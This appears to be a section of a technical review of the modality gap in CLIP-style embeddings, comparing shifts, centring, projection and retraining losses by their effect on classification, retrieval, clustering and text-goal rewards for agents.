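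### What a shift does to the ranking

To move the embeddings along the gap vector Δ, Liang and colleagues subtracted λΔ from every image embedding, added λΔ to every text embedding, and rescaled the results to length 1. At λ = 0.5, the two averages meet halfway before the rescaling. Without the rescaling, the score of a frame x for a goal sentence g is:

(x − λΔ)·(g + λΔ) = x·g + λ x·Δ − λ Δ·g − λ²|Δ|²

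For a fixed sentence, the last two terms are the same in every frame. Moving only the image embeddings gives x·g − λ Δ·g, which ranks the frames exactly as x·g does, even if the gap closes completely. Moving only the sentence embedding gives x·g + λ x·Δ, which can rank them differently because x·Δ changes from frame to frame.

This extra term alters the goal-independent term of the score, x'·m_T, where x' is the frame's deviation from the average image. Because Δ = m_I − m_T, the goal-independent term becomes:

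x'·[(1 − λ) m_T + λ m_I]

At λ = 1, x'·m_I replaces x'·m_T, so the score favours frames that resemble the average image instead of frames that resemble captions in general. If that average comes from the agent's own early frames, the agent might earn extra reward for lying on the floor, whatever the goal.

Rescaling the sentence embedding multiplies all its scores by the same number, so the order of the frames doesn't change. But a shifted image embedding has length √(1 − 2λ x·Δ + λ²|Δ|²), which differs between frames. Frames with a larger x·Δ become shorter, so dividing by the length raises their scores more. The table shows two invented frames for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", with λ = 1, |Δ| = 0.82 and Δ·g = −0.36. This value of Δ·g is about the average that follows from Liang and colleagues' figures.

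| Frame | x·g | x·Δ | Image moved | Image moved and rescaled | Sentence moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.608 | 0.57 |
| Standing | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.622 | 0.60 |

Moving the images alone preserves the kneeling robot's lead of 0.01. Rescaling them reverses it, and so does moving the sentence.

Centring brings the averages together by moving both to the origin. Subtracting m_I from the images and m_T from the sentences gives x'·g', which contains only the signal. Centring and a full shift both reduce the gap to 0, but only centring removes the goal-independent term, so the size of the remaining gap doesn't show whether a reward has improved. Rescaling the centred frames would again change their order, because it divides each score by the length of x'. Standardization also divides each entry of the embedding by its standard deviation. An entry that barely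 varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

Shifting the embeddings also raises the offset. With Liang and colleagues' figures, λ = 0.5 raises the average score of a random pair from about 0.15 to about 0.38 after rescaling. If success ends the episode, an agent that never finishes would collect more than twice as much reward per step as it would without the shift.

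### Shifting a finished model

Liang and colleagues tried shifts in both directions on five classification tasks with CLIP ViT-B/16 and reported the best result for each.

| Task | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Gap at the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 categories) | 90.13% | 90.81% | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 categories) | 66.58% | 67.37% | Narrower |
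| EuroSAT (satellite photos) | 54.10% | 56.45% | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89% | 53.96% | Wider |
| HatefulMemes | 58.00% | 58.11% | Wider |

Three of the five tasks scored best with a wider gap. The gains on the last two tasks mean little, because the best of many shifts is unlikely to score worse than no shift.

In classification, the term that can change the results is −λ Δ·g, a bonus that differs between sentences. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show that this bonus can explain why large shifts hurt. They link it to hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be the nearest neighbours of very many others. Here, a hub is a category label that CLIP assigns to too many images.

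They applied shifts from λ = −0.5 to 0.5 to CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten classification datasets. As λ rose, the gap shrank steadily, while average accuracy rose slightly and then fell. At λ = 0.5, average accuracy was 15.1 points below the unshifted model's. Across the ten datasets, the best setting corrected 3,487 wrong predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong, while the worst corrected 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong. In the worst setting, on average, two thirds of the newly wrong predictions were assigned to five labels per dataset.

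The labels that gained predictions were mostly those with the largest bonus. The rank correlation between a label's bonus and the number of images assigned to that label averaged 0.74. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the shifted scores, predictions spread across more labels again on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them. The bonus was therefore one cause of the damage.

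A fairness test by Liang and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked CLIP to label photographs of faces, with some offensive labels among the choices. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive answers, but widening it too far produced more non-human labels such as "gorilla", and narrowing it too much produced more crime-related ones. The two directions of shift seem to have favoured different labels.

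A text-goal reward compares frames rather than labels, and the corresponding bonus is λ x·Δ. A frame with a large x·Δ gets a higher score for every sentence, so it would appear too often in search results, and an agent would learn to produce it. Sato and colleagues note that their algebra also applies to searches of a fixed collection, but they did not test retrieval and say that narrowing the gap may well help there.

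They also centred the embeddings after each shift, which reduced the average variation in accuracy across the whole range of λ from 18.5 points to 0.2. Centring an unshifted model had mixed effects, from a loss of 4.2 points on pictures of flowers to a gain of 4.1 on satellite photos. Removing the averages therefore does not reliably improve classification. It has a clearer justification for a reward, because it removes the goal-independent term.

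### Deleting dimensions and projecting

A few entries of the embedding account for most of the gap. Schrodi and colleagues set entries to 0 one at a time, starting with the one that differed most between modalities, and rescaled the embeddings after each deletion. The gap closed gradually, but performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered.

They illustrate the drop with made-up four-entry embeddings. One vector is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its correct match is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong match is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The large first entries dominate the cosine similarities, which are 0.995 for the correct match and 0.975 for the wrong one. Without the first entry, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong match scores higher. Deleting an entry removes its contribution to the score and also changes how much normalization scales up the remaining entries.

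Schrodi and colleagues suggest a more general reason why simple repairs fail, which is that images and texts may be arranged differently within their own regions. For several image collections, they averaged the embeddings of each category and ranked its neighbours by distance, once for images and once for texts. They then measured the share of neighbour pairs that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings, which is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. For CLIP ViT-B/16 it was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on the larger collections, and for SigLIP it was about 0.50 on all of them. A shift moves all the embeddings of one type together without rearranging them, so it cannot align images and texts that are arranged differently. However, the measure gives distant neighbours as much weight as close ones, so it could miss agreement about the few nearest categories.

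Yi and colleagues find the main directions in which the images and the texts each spread and keep only those the two sets share, instead of shifting embeddings or deleting single entries. For COCO, this leaves 212 of CLIP ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions. They then project every embedding onto the shared directions, or onto the most informative of them, and rescale. They prove that this aligns matching pairs perfectly if images and texts occupy two different flat slices of the space and the similarities among images match those among texts. Schrodi and colleagues' neighbour lists suggest that the second condition does not hold, and Yi and colleagues concede this.

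The projection was tested on COCO retrieval with CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap was measured as the angle between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the shift was sized to reduce that angle by about as much as the projection did.

| Treatment | Angle between averages | Text-to-image Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2° | 35.33% | 70.21% |
| Shift | 68.5° | 35.13% | 69.85% |
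| Deletion of dimensions | 76.0° | 31.23% | 65.00% |
| Projection onto shared directions | 68.1° | 35.22% | 70.22% |

Projection neither harmed nor improved retrieval, and it closed only a small part of the gap there. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/32, it narrowed the gap much further, from 74.7 to 5.4 degrees, but classification accuracy fell from 89.0 to 86.4 per cent. A shift of similar size cut accuracy to 81.0 per cent. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, projection lowered accuracy by less than one point. According to the theorem, projection should improve alignment, but in these tests it only narrowed the gap with less harm than the shift.

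### Comparing models with different gaps

Comparing trained models avoids the side effects of altering one, but differences in model size and training data can hide the gap's effect, as they did in Schrodi and colleagues' comparison of 98 models. Among models trained on large datasets, the rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.58 for COCO retrieval and 0.62 for ImageNet classification.

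They then compared each model only with others trained on the same data, using five groups of 7 to 20 models and running both tests on each group. By their relative measure of the gap, a narrower gap went with better performance in seven of the ten comparisons. Only three of the ten were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the wider gap. If the gap had no effect, seven or more of the ten would favour a narrower gap by chance about 17 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that a narrow gap helps. The retrieval test used images to search for texts, the opposite direction to a reward, but Schrodi and colleagues report similar results for text-to-image search.

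Differences in training can easily hide the gap's effect on performance, as in one group that mixed ordinary CLIP models with CLIP-A models. CLIP-A models have larger encoders but process fewer image and text tokens during training. Schrodi and colleagues expect the shorter captions to widen the gap, but the larger encoders still perform well. Within each type, models with a narrower gap tended to do better on COCO retrieval, but neither correlation was significant.

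Larger models still have the gap. On ImageNet, Yi and colleagues measured an angle of 71.0 degrees between the average image and text embeddings for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 77.3 degrees for the larger ViT-L/14, while accuracy rose from 63.3 to 75.6 per cent. More training data did not remove the gap either. Among models trained on the unfiltered web collections that Schrodi and colleagues examined, the gap on COCO was 0.73 for the smallest collection and 0.88 for one about a thousand times larger.

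Shifting the embeddings can lower accuracy in larger models too. When Sato and colleagues repeated their experiment on ViT-L/14, shifting with λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on average and by 22.0 points on ImageNet.

### Training with a different loss

Retraining lets the encoders rearrange the embeddings, which a shift cannot do. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager and colleagues propose a loss called xNCE, which swaps the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch before computing the similarities. Every matching pair still consists of an image and its text, but between a swapped pair and an unswapped one, the loss compares two images or two texts. If a fraction r of the pairs is swapped, about 2r(1 − r) of all comparisons are of this kind, which is 2 per cent at r = 0.01 and 50 per cent at r = 0.5.

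Moving the image and text clouds apart normally lowers the similarity of every mismatched pair. xNCE also counts two unrelated images or two unrelated texts as a mismatched pair, and moving the clouds apart does not separate those. The move still pushes each image away from its own caption, so opening a gap reduces the loss by less.

Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO with this loss. The table compares the results with their runs using the ordinary loss, one with a learned temperature and one with a raised temperature. It also includes a regularized loss from Fahim and colleagues, which adds terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings over the sphere.

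| Training loss | Gap | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| Regularized | 0.12 | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, r = 0.01 | 0.12 | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, r = 0.05 | 0.08 | 75.5% | 50.7% |
| xNCE, r = 0.5 | 0.05 | 75.4% | 46.3% |

With r = 0.01, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, but text-to-image recall changed by 0.04 points, less than it varied between training runs. The high-temperature model had an even smaller gap and by far the worst recall, so the gap's size is little use for predicting retrieval quality unless you know how training narrowed it.

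Accuracy on ImageNet did rise at r = 0.01, but the gain is hard to attribute to the narrower gap, because accuracy fell as larger values of r narrowed the gap further. All these models started from ordinary CLIP, which already had the gap, and COCO supplied both the training and the test data. A model trained with xNCE from the start might behave differently.

The high-temperature model was the worst at retrieval but the best at identifying objects in images. Mager and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object. Its average precision was 18 per cent with the ordinary loss, 29 per cent with xNCE at r = 0.5, and 70 per cent at the high temperature. Identifying objects evidently requires something different from matching one caption to one photo.

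### Single matches and groups

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti et al., 2026) builds a general argument on this distinction. CLIP can retrieve a cat photo's caption as long as it scores that caption above all others, even if all the scores are low. Clustering cat photos with cat captions requires every item to lie close to the cluster's centre, but the modality gap pushes the photos to one side and the captions to the other.

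They first shifted the embeddings of a CLIP-type model for captioned videos to close the gap. This raised V-Measure, a score out of 100 for how well clusters match the true categories, by 17.5 points, but hardly changed retrieval. They also trained models with a loss that pulls matching pairs together and spreads their midpoints over the sphere. The table compares these models with ones trained on the ordinary loss with a learned temperature.

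| Dataset | Gap | Recall@1 | V-Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images and category names) | 0.86 → 0.09 | 82.0 → 82.4 | 67.0 → 67.9 |
| COCO (photos and captions) | 0.47 → 0.03 | 74.6 → 70.3 | 13.0 → 23.6 |
| AV-MNIST (digits as images, sound and text) | 0.20 → 0.09 | 87.1 → 88.7 | 77.6 → 82.7 |
| MSR-VTT (videos, sound and captions) | 0.29 → 0.07 | 34.2 → 32.8 | 23.3 → 32.1 |

Grassucci and colleagues conclude that their loss improves clustering and preserves retrieval. The clustering gains on COCO and MSR-VTT are large, but recall on COCO drops by 4.3 points, which is more than marginal.

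Their argument that the gap doesn't affect retrieval also assumes that the gap is the same for every pair. As evidence, they report that the similarity of matching COCO pairs averages 0.334 with a variance of 0.005, which they treat as nearly 0. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07. An agent's reward may depend on differences of 0.02, so a gap that is constant enough for clustering can still vary too much for a reward.

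A text-goal reward with one sentence resembles retrieval more than clustering, so the clustering gains probably would not carry over to it.

### From retrieval to a trained agent

If text-to-image retrieval is a fair guide to a text-goal reward, Mager and colleagues' results predict that an agent would learn about equally well from the xNCE model and the ordinary fine-tuned one, despite the large difference in their gaps, and less well from the high-temperature model. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that a moderate shift or projection would make little difference, and that deleting dimensions would make learning worse.

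These predictions could fail because COCO photos differ in almost everything, while an agent's frames show one robot against one background. A change in x·Δ might be too small to affect the ranking of unrelated photos, and therefore Recall@1, but still be larger than the difference in score between a kneeling robot and a crouching one.

A shift could also raise the scores of unusual frames that are not in the test collection, and an agent could find those frames. The six studies measured performance on classification, retrieval, clustering and similar tasks, and none trained an agent on the altered embeddings.
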